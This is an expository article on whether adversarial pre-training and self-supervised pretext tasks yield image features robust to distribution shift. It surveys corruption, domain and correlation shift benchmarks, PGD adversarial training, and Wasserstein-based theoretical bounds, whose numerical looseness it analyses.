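# Adversarial pre-training and self-supervised pretext tasks as ways to learn features that survive distribution shift

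## What does it mean for pre-trained features to be robust?

Pre-training means training a neural network on a large general dataset before training it further on the task of interest. The further training starts with the features the network has already learned, which are the numbers it computes from an input and uses to make a prediction. Features that work well on data resembling the training set often work worse on data that differ from it, and researchers try to reduce this drop during pre-training in two ways. Adversarial pre-training trains the network on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a small fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible. Pretext-task pre-training trains the network on a task whose labels a program can generate from the data alone, such as predicting the angle of a rotated image, in the hope that the resulting features will also work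 on kinds of data absent from training. Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards.

### Reusing an ImageNet network

Suppose someone wants to identify flowers and has only the Oxford 102 Flowers dataset to train on, with 20 training images for each of 102 classes, or 2,040 in total. That is very little for a network with millions of weights, so the usual remedy is to start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer of that network outputs ImageNet classes, so a new layer, the head, replaces it. The remaining layers form the feature extractor, which turns a photograph into a vector (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network). The head maps that vector to the flower classes.

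In the notation of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, the prediction for an input $x$ is

$$f_{v,B}(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x),$$

where $g_B$ is the feature extractor with weights $B$ and $v$ is the head. Pre-training supplies starting weights $B_0$. A linear probe keeps $B = B_0$ and fits only $v$ to the flower images. Full fine-tuning starts from $B_0$ and updates $v$ and $B$ together by gradient descent, so the features themselves change. With ordinary ImageNet networks, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, measured 91.8% accuracy on the flowers for the linear probe and 97.1% for full fine-tuning.

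The flowers example is fairly typical. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 datasets. Fine-tuning beat a linear classifier on frozen features (a linear probe) in 179 of the 192 pairings and beat training from scratch in 189, though on some datasets the gain over training from scratch was slight (93.3% against 92.7% for one network on Stanford Cars). Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally gave better features. But four training choices, including two common regularisers, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point while changing linear-probe accuracy on the new datasets about as much as swapping the best network for the worst. Two networks can therefore perform similarly on the pre-training task even though their features differ a good deal in how useful they are on other datasets, which leaves room for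 a better pre-training objective.

### Three kinds of shift

All of these figures come from test images of the same kind as the training images. Kumar and colleagues average the loss on such data over a distribution $P_{\text{id}}$ (in-distribution) and the loss on other data over a different distribution $P_{\text{ood}}$ (out-of-distribution, or OOD). The gap can be large. An ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, gets 98% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images but 82% on images from another dataset, STL. "Out-of-distribution" means only that the two distributions differ, but how they differ matters a great deal.

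In a corruption shift, the input is degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C is its smaller counterpart. Researchers are supposed to test on these corruptions without training on them, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks handle unfamiliar damage. For each corruption type, a network's score is its total error over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, an early deep network. The mean over the 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019, but much of that improvement came from better accuracy on clean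 images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error, they found that corruption increased the ResNets' error at least as much as AlexNet's.

A domain shift changes the style or source of the data but keeps the same classes. PACS, the benchmark introduced by Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, contains 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Experimenters train on three domains and test on the fourth, repeating this with each domain as the test set. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, call this the leave-one-domain-out rule, which allows no adaptation to the test domain. In the 2017 experiments, an ImageNet-pre-trained AlexNet fine-tuned on the other three domains scored 87.7% on photos and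 54.1% on sketches. The photo score overstates generalization to an unseen domain, because ImageNet consists of photographs and the model had already trained on them. The same caution applies to any PACS result that starts from ImageNet weights.

Correlation shift is subtler because the test images need not look unusual. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the bird. The bird is the core feature, which determines the label, and the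 background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label only in training. A ResNet-50 that started from pre-trained weights and went through standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average is so high because Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the *training* data, so papers on this benchmark also report accuracy for the worst group. Waterbirds is still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports scores on the original dataset and on a version with corrected labels.

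Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the contrast between PACS-like and Waterbirds-like data into a pair of formulas. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ range over features that do not determine the label. Some of these features occur in only one of the two distributions (call that set $\mathcal{S}$), and the others occur in both (call that set $\mathcal{T}$). Then

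$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

The first quantity, diversity shift, measures how much of the data involves features that the other distribution lacks, such as pencil strokes when all the training images are photographs or paintings. The second, correlation shift, measures how much the relation between shared features and the label $y$ has changed. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. PACS has high diversity shift and low correlation shift. Noise or snow that never occurred in training would also count as diversity shift, but researchers usually test corruption separately, partly because those tests need only one source of training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026),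 a paper on additive models, still sorts shifts this way.

Ye and colleagues ran a range of algorithms designed for OOD data on both groups of benchmarks, and most of the algorithms beat plain training on no more than one of the two kinds of shift. A good result on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on Waterbirds.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration chosen to make a particular network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed how cheaply one can be made. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and move every value a tiny amount in that direction:

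$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, computed by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Adding $\eta$ to an ImageNet photograph changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified it, although a person could not see the difference.

Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

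$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For each training example, the inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimization then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it limits the change to each pixel value separately. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others hardly change.

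Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies FGSM in several small steps with a correction after each. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Take a training image $x$ and start from a random point $x^0$ within the budget around it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image $x^t$.
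3. Move each pixel value by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: return any value more than $\varepsilon$ away from the original to the limit. Values must also stay in the valid pixel range, which implementations enforce by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

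In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 pixel scale, with seven steps of size 2. A pixel with value 120 could therefore range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. After the seventh step, the training algorithm updates the weights on the perturbed image, with the original label. Each weight update needs about eight forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

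The method rests on two approximations. The first is to treat the gradient at the inner maximum as a valid direction for the outer minimisation. Danskin's theorem justifies this, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, although the adversarial loss still fell steadily in practice. The second is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the worst one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses were tightly bunched. This makes much worse perturbations unlikely for attacks of this type, though it cannot exclude them. Networks trained with a weaker inner search, single-step FGSM, showed no resistance to PGD when the perturbation budget was large.

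The 2017 results on CIFAR-10, though dated, show the usual pattern of adversarial training lowering accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of clean images correctly.

Adversarial pre-training moves this objective to the first stage. Salman and colleagues train the network to minimise the worst-case loss on ImageNet under an $\ell_2$ budget. They then discard the ImageNet head, as before, and adapt the rest of the network to a task such as the flowers, using a linear probe or full fine-tuning on ordinary images.

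### Self-supervised learning and pretext tasks

Self-supervised learning makes its training labels from the data, so it needs no human annotation. The survey *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) describes a process that takes raw inputs $x_i$, may modify them, and returns pairs $(x_i, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is a pseudo-label. For rotation prediction, a program rotates each photograph by a multiple of 90 degrees and records the angle as $z_i$. The network then trains on these pairs as it would on human-labeled data.

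People call rotation prediction a pretext task because, as *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) explains, solving it is only a means to a good pre-trained model. Afterwards, we discard the rotation head and keep the feature extractor for the 2,040 labelled flowers. The hope is that a network needs features for heads and legs to tell which way up a dog is, and that these features also help it recognise the dog in a cartoon.

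Contrastive learning, a later and more successful family of methods, makes two altered views of each input, such as different crops or colours. It trains the network to give the two views similar features and to push apart the features of different inputs. The second objective guards against collapse, which *Evolutionary Machine Learning meets Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes as the network producing the same representation for several different inputs.

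The two proposals can also work together, because PGD needs only a loss to increase, and the loss of a pretext task will do.

### Four outcomes under one name

Papers in this area use "robustness" or "better features" to describe at least four different results. One is clean accuracy on a new task, such as the flower classifier's score on ordinary flower photographs. A higher score there means that the features transfer better, but it doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift, because there was no shift between the flower training set and the flower test set.

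Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack, norm and budget are stated. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that this kind of robustness had become so popular that many papers simply called it "robustness". Adversarial accuracy measures the worst case over tiny changes tailored to the network, whereas their corruption scores are averages over changes that are not tailored to it and are often plainly visible.

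OOD accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data from a shifted distribution with the same classes, and it should be reported separately for each kind of shift. It may be an average over test domains or the score on the worst domain or group. On Waterbirds, these two measures can differ by almost 40 points.

Improving a network on one measure may not improve it on another. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about eight points. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still made predictions much steadier under common, untargeted perturbations. Theorists have also asked whether resistance to small perturbations guarantees anything about performance on shifted data. Their main argument uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become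 another.

Detecting OOD inputs is a different problem, in which the network has to recognise that an input does not belong to its training distribution. If someone shows the flower classifier a bicycle, for instance, it should flag the image because no class is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise list research on such "unknown unknowns" separately from their own subject. The two aims can conflict. A classifier that treats a sketched horse just like a photographed one has good OOD accuracy on PACS, but the more completely its features ignore the difference between sketch and photograph, the less they help a detector identify the input as a sketch.

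## Does robustness to small perturbations guarantee accuracy on shifted data?

Robustness to small perturbations guarantees accuracy on shifted data, almost by definition, when the shift is itself a small perturbation of each input. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) builds the main theoretical case for adversarial pre-training on this observation. It bounds a network's loss on every distribution close to its training distribution, then extends the bound to a downstream task. But the bounds are so loose that no image dataset is large enough to make them informative, and the extension to the downstream task applies only to the network before fine-tuning.

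### Measuring a shift by how far the data move

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a heap of sand and measures the least effort that would reshape one heap into another. A transport plan $\pi$ pairs points $u$ of a distribution $P$ with points $v$ of a distribution $Q$. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

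With $p=2$ this is a root-mean-square distance. As $p$ grows, the longest moves count for more, and in the limit $W_\infty$ is the length of the longest move in a plan chosen to make that length as small as possible. Suppose two collections of four images share three images, and the fourth differs by 0.4 in a single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the optimal plan moves only the fourth image, then $W_2=\sqrt{0.4^2/4}=0.2$ and $W_\infty=0.4$.

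Let $P_0$ be the distribution that produces the training images, $P_n$ the $n$ training images themselves, and $R_P(w)$ the average loss on $P$ of a network with weights $w$. Yi and colleagues define the OOD generalisation error as the gap between the loss on the training images and the loss on the worst distribution within distance $r$ of $P_0$:

$$\mathcal{E}_p(r)=\Big|\sup_{P:\,W_p(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)\;-\;R_{P_n}(w)\Big|.$$

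At $r=0$ this is the ordinary generalisation gap between training data and new data. The rule linking an image to its label stays fixed, so only the distribution of images changes. A small gap does not mean high accuracy. A network that gives every class the same probability for every image has a gap of zero but is useless. The theory therefore also requires a low training loss.

### Why a W∞ shift amounts to a bounded attack

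Write $f(w,x)$ for the loss at image $x$. A network is input-robust at radius $r$ if the worst nearby perturbation changes its loss by no more than $\kappa$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|_p\le r}\big|f(w,x+\delta)-f(w,x)\big|\Big]\le\kappa.$$

The link between this property and distribution shift is an identity:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}f(w,x+\delta)\Big].$$

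The right-hand side is the expected loss after an attacker moves each image to the worst point within $r$ of it. No image moves further than $r$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball, and the left-hand side must be at least as large. Conversely, moving each image at most $r$ can turn $P_0$ into any given distribution in the ball. The loss on that distribution cannot exceed the right-hand side, because the attacker already chooses the worst move for each image.

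The right-hand side is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise, taken over the whole distribution instead of the training set. So adversarial loss and worst-case loss under a $W_\infty$ shift are equal. This may guarantee little accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is only 45.8% accurate on some distribution within $W_\infty$ distance 8/255 of the test images.

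### From the training images to the whole distribution

Nobody can observe $P_0$ directly, so Yi and colleagues work from the training images, adapting an argument from Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010). They divide the space of possible images into $N$ cells, each so small that no two images in it differ by more than $r$ in any pixel value. A new image in the same cell as a training image is within $r$ of it, and a further shift of up to $r$ leaves it within $2r$. If the network is input-robust at radius $2r$ on the training images, its loss on the shifted image differs from its loss on the training image by at most $\kappa$, averaged over the training set.

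New images may also fall into the cells in different proportions from the training images, and some will fall into cells with no training image at all. A standard inequality for counts limits the total mismatch to roughly $\sqrt{N/n}$, and the mismatch can cost at most $M$ per unit, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. This gives the paper's first theorem. With probability at least $1-\tau$, for every $r_0\le r$,

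$$\mathcal{E}_\infty(r_0)\;\le\;\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\tau)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in an image and $D$ is the largest possible sum of absolute differences between two images. The power of $2d$ is a very large upper limit on the number of cells. The bound does not include the number of weights in the network, which Yi and colleagues consider an advantage over earlier bounds that grow with model size.

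The $W_2$ version needs an extra step, because two distributions can be close on average even if a few images move a long way. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $\kappa$ of the images move further than $r/\kappa$, and those images add at most $M\kappa$ to the loss. The network must be input-robust at an $\ell_2$ radius of $2r/\kappa$. The bound becomes $(M+1)\kappa$ plus a square root like the one above, with $2\kappa^2D/r^2+1$ as the exponent.

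### What adversarial training contributes

Adversarial training is one way to obtain input-robustness. If the adversarial loss on the training images is at most $\kappa_0$, then the clean loss is also at most $\kappa_0$, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Within the perturbation budget, the loss can change by at most $2\kappa_0$ on average. These bounds add up to $3\kappa_0$, so the loss on the worst distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball is at most $3\kappa_0$ plus the square-root term.

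Yi and colleagues then prove that training reaches a low adversarial loss. After $T$ steps of gradient descent, with enough inner steps to find each perturbation, the expected adversarial training loss exceeds its minimum by at most

$$\frac{G^2L}{T\mu^2},$$

where $G$ limits the size of the gradient, $L$ limits how fast it changes, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the gradient pulls towards the minimum. They summarise the combined result as an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt{n}+1/T$ on shifted data, up to logarithmic factors. The "order" hides the power of $2d$.

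The convergence proof relies on assumptions that deep classifiers do not generally meet. It requires the gradients to vary smoothly with both weights and inputs, which rules out networks built from ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. It also requires every stationary point of the adversarial objective to be a global minimum, which other researchers have observed or proved for some very wide networks. The most doubtful assumption is that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downwards in every direction around each training image. Yi and colleagues call this reasonable for small perturbations, but if the loss curves upwards at an image, restricting the perturbation to a smaller ball does not make it concave. For example, the usual cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input, not strongly concave as the proof requires.

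Low adversarial loss on the training set often does not carry over to test images, which makes a failed convergence proof matter more. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adversarial performance on test data typically starts to worsen soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while training continues. Researchers call this robust overfitting. By the identity above, adversarial test loss is the loss under the worst $W_\infty$ shift, so robust overfitting widens the gap that the first theorem bounds.

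### Putting numbers into the bound

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d=3{,}072$. With values between 0 and 1, $D$ can reach 3,072 too. Suppose the network is input-robust at 8/255, the budget Mądry and colleagues used. The theorem asks for robustness at $2r$, so $r=4/255$, and

$$\frac{2D}{r^2}=\frac{6{,}144}{(4/255)^2}\approx 25\text{ million}.$$

The limit on the number of cells is therefore 6,144 raised to the power of 25 million, a number with about 95 million digits. The square-root term falls below $M$ only if there are about that many training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Since the loss can never exceed $M$, the bound gives no information. With the budget of 2/255 that Yi and colleagues used in their $\ell_\infty$ training, the exponent rises to about 400 million. Their $\ell_2$ budget of 1/6 gives an exponent of about 885,000 in the $W_2$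 version of the bound.

Some of this comes from the formula rather than the problem, because the exponent $2D/r^2$ depends on the units. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies both $D$ and $r$ by 255 and so divides the exponent by 255, but the number of cells cannot depend on the pixel scale. Replacing $D$ with $D^2$ would remove this dependence and make the exponent even larger.

A plain grid does far better. Cutting the range of each pixel value into 64 steps gives $64^{3072}$ cells, or about $10^{5549}$. That is still far too many for a useful bound, and no other partition of the full space fixes the problem. There are $2^{3072}$ images whose values are all 0 or 1. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere, so each needs its own cell unless the cells span the whole pixel range. A useful bound has to rely on the fact that real images fill only a tiny part of this space.

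The ball is also small compared with the shifts that researchers care about. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves a CIFAR-10 image quite recognisable, but the largest change among the image's 3,072 values is typically around 0.35, or roughly 90/255, and the $\ell_2$ distance between the image and its noisy copy is about 5.5. Ordinary corruption can thus lie far outside the region in which adversarial training gives robustness. Yi and colleagues measured higher accuracy on most kinds of corrupted images after adversarial training, but their theorem cannot explain that improvement.

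They say that the results do not apply to distributions far from the training data. Their example is ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, in which most pixels differ from those of a photograph. The same reasoning excludes the sketches in PACS and the images in Waterbirds, where swapping land for water changes the whole background.

### Carrying the bound to a downstream task

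The theorem about pre-training starts from a network with weights $w_{\text{pre}}$, trained on data from a distribution $Q_0$. Suppose its loss is at most $\kappa_{\text{pre}}$ on every distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of $Q_0$. Then for a downstream task with distribution $P_0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w_{\text{pre}})\;\le\;\kappa_{\text{pre}}+2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0).$$

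The total variation distance, TV, is half the total absolute difference between two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. The proof uses the identity for $W_\infty$ shifts, which expresses the worst-case losses around $P_0$ and $Q_0$ as averages of the same function, the highest loss within $r$ of an image. That function lies between 0 and $M$, so its two averages can differ by at most $M$ times the total absolute difference, which is $2M\,\mathrm{TV}$.

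As printed, the bound is uninformative once total variation reaches 1/2, since it then allows a loss of $M$ or more. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because for a function between 0 and $M$, its averages under the two distributions cannot differ by more than $M\,\mathrm{TV}$, but removing it helps little. If a downstream task consists of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with classes of equal size and photographs from the same source, total variation is already 0.9. It stays below 1/2 only if the task includes more than half of the pre-training classes. For a network that moves from ImageNet to enlarged CIFAR-10 images, total variation is presumably close to 1, because blur distinguishes those images from nearly every ImageNet photograph.

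Unlike the Wasserstein distance, total variation also ignores how far apart images are. If two collections contain one image each, and those images differ by 1/255 in a single pixel, the collections are 1/255 apart in $W_\infty$ but have a total variation of 1. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) reject total variation as a measure of OOD shift for this reason in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

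The $W_2$ version has the same problems and also requires more of pre-training. The pre-trained network must have low loss on every distribution within a radius of $\sqrt{2D^2\,\mathrm{TV}+r_2^2}$, where $r_2$ is the radius wanted downstream. With $D=3{,}072$ and a total variation of 0.01, that radius is about 434. Two images of CIFAR-10 size can be at most about 55 apart, so the pre-trained network would need low loss on every possible distribution of such images.

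Even with a small total variation, the theorem would not describe transfer as people practise it, because it uses the same loss function and labelling rule for both tasks. The flower classifier has a new head, whereas the low loss on ImageNet labels was achieved with the old one. Yi and colleagues remark that self-supervised pre-training fits their framework if the labels are artificial, such as hidden words that the network must fill in. The theorem then bounds the error at filling in words on the downstream data, not the error on the downstream task.

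The bound also doesn't cover fine-tuning. It applies to $w_{\text{pre}}$, the point from which fine-tuning starts, and the proof doesn't rule out later updates erasing the advantage. Yi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a better initialisation and use experiments to study what happens afterwards. The theory isn't specific to adversarial pre-training, since it applies to any method that produces input-robustness. Yi and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary training also finds the most robust solution under some conditions, though much more slowly.

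### The earlier penalty approach

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, had already trained networks against Wasserstein shifts. Instead of fixing a radius, they let the adversary move each example $z_0$ as far as it likes and charge it for the distance. Training minimises the average of

$$\varphi_\gamma(w;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(w;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

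where $\ell$ is the loss, $c$ is usually the squared Euclidean distance and $\gamma$ is the price. A duality result connects this to a fixed radius $\rho$, with the Wasserstein distance $W_c$ measured in units of the cost $c$:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_\gamma(w;Z)]\big\}.$$

Any penalty weight $\gamma$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the loss is smooth in the input, subtracting the penalty with a large enough $\gamma$ also makes the inner problem strongly concave, so gradient ascent finds its single maximum. Sinha and colleagues get this concavity by choosing $\gamma$, whereas Yi and colleagues later assumed it.

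The guarantee covers only small perturbations, because a large penalty on distance keeps the adversary's examples close to the original data. It also requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. In experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks and did worse against large ones.

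The guarantee for new data contains an error term that grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of weights to examples. For 20 million weights and 50,000 images, that square root is 20, before multiplying by other constants. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds "may be too large" for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave the error term out of the plots that compare the certificate with test performance. Yi and colleagues objected to the dependence on model size. Their own bound removes it, but the corresponding factor for CIFAR-10 has about 47 million digits.

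Sinha and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by applying the duality result to a set of test examples. The same idea works for the $W_\infty$ identity. Given 10,000 test images that played no part in training, the worst-case error rate on those images underestimates the true worst-case rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence, and this bound doesn't require covering image space. The worst case for each image is still difficult to compute, since PGD can miss the strongest attack. It also matters whether one computes errors or losses. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) defines the worst-case error rate over a Wasserstein ball directly, separately from the surrogate loss that training uses.

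The penalty formulation is still common. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) builds on it for image classification on CIFAR-10 and for control problems with uncertain physical parameters.

### Later and tighter bounds

In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed that Xu and Mannor's bound can depend less heavily on the total number of cells, $N$. In their version, $N$ enters through its logarithm, multiplied by the number of cells that contain training examples. On real image datasets, those cells were a minute fraction of the total.

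This improvement does not help with adversarial training, where the cells must be only a few 255ths wide. If every training image then has its own cell, the number of occupied cells equals $n$ and the bound again exceeds the largest possible loss. Kawaguchi and colleagues also projected about 60,000 images randomly onto three dimensions and divided that space into 100 cells, of which the images occupied fewer than 30. But images in the same cell can differ greatly in their pixels, so robustness to small perturbations no longer controls how much the loss varies within it. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) starts from the same kind of partition for shifted data and connects robustness to the sharpness of the minimum that training finds.

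Liu and colleagues give the adversary two budgets, one for perturbations, measured by Wasserstein distance, and one for sampling error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their training method reduced robust overfitting in experiments. Their theorem still contains a covering number, which they defend by arguing that real images have few intrinsic dimensions (about 26 for CIFAR-10 and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet). This is the right kind of assumption, but dividing each of 26 dimensions into 64 steps still gives about $10^{47}$ cells. With 50,000 images, the sampling budget would have to be around $10^{43}$, which would let the adversary put nearly all the probability on the single worst image.

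Another line of work enlarges the Wasserstein ball around the training sample until the robust loss on the sample is an upper bound on the true loss. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) points out that in the original version of this argument, the radius shrinks very slowly with more data when the inputs have many dimensions. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) aims to break this curse of dimensionality, and *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) seeks exact bounds with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ in a general setting. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that rate for its own problem. In these results the ball mostly covers sampling error, so a guarantee against a real shift needs a larger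 ball. A $1/\sqrt n$ rate also doesn't show that a bound is useful, since the bound of Yi and colleagues has the same rate.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues obtained informative bounds by adding random noise to the classifier's input before each prediction. Nearby inputs then produce overlapping distributions of noisy inputs, so the classifier's expected accuracy on them cannot differ much. Averaging over the pairs in a transport plan bounds the change in accuracy for any shift within Wasserstein distance $\rho$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is $\operatorname{erf}(\rho/(2\sqrt{2}\sigma))$, which involves no covering number and requires no assumption about the network.

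With $\sigma=0.4$, for example, a shift that moves images by 0.1 on average in $\ell_2$ distance can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. For the noise that moves each image by 5.5, the limit is essentially 100 points. Kumar and colleagues get guarantees for larger shifts by measuring distance in terms of a known transformation instead of pixels. For colour shifts on CIFAR-10, a classifier that randomly picks one colour channel kept a certified accuracy of 87.1% however large the shift. This method requires a formula for the transformation in advance, which isn't available for changes in weather or facial expression, which they list as future work.

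The closest recent result on transfer is *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). It analyses a simplified transformer that is adversarially trained once and then receives ordinary labelled examples of a new task in its input. The weights stay fixed, so neither a new head nor fine-tuning can undo the robustness. When a task's data come from a Gaussian mixture, the model's adversarial error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the task's distribution. This is a much stronger transfer result than the total variation bound, but it covers linear transformers on attacked inputs, not deep image networks on shifted data.

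## Why might adversarial training produce features worth reusing?

A guarantee about a pre-trained network's loss no longer holds once someone replaces its head, because only the feature extractor carries over. Researchers have therefore studied what adversarial training does to the features. The main explanation for why these features might be reusable is that adversarial training discourages the network from relying on patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and removes faint mixtures of unrelated features from individual hidden units. Theorists have proved versions of this explanation in simplified models and shown that a new task can then inherit robustness without further adversarial training. These proofs concern accuracy under adversarial perturbations, and none bounds accuracy on corrupted photographs, sketches or birds against the wrong background.

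### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples exist because images contain patterns that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

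$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its correlation with the label turns negative. Suppose a faint texture raises certain pixel values by 2/255 in photographs of cats and lowers them by 2/255 in photographs of dogs. A classifier could predict the label reliably by averaging over those pixels, but an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 could turn one texture into the other. Ordinary training does not penalize reliance on the texture, but adversarial training does, because that reliance raises the loss under attack.

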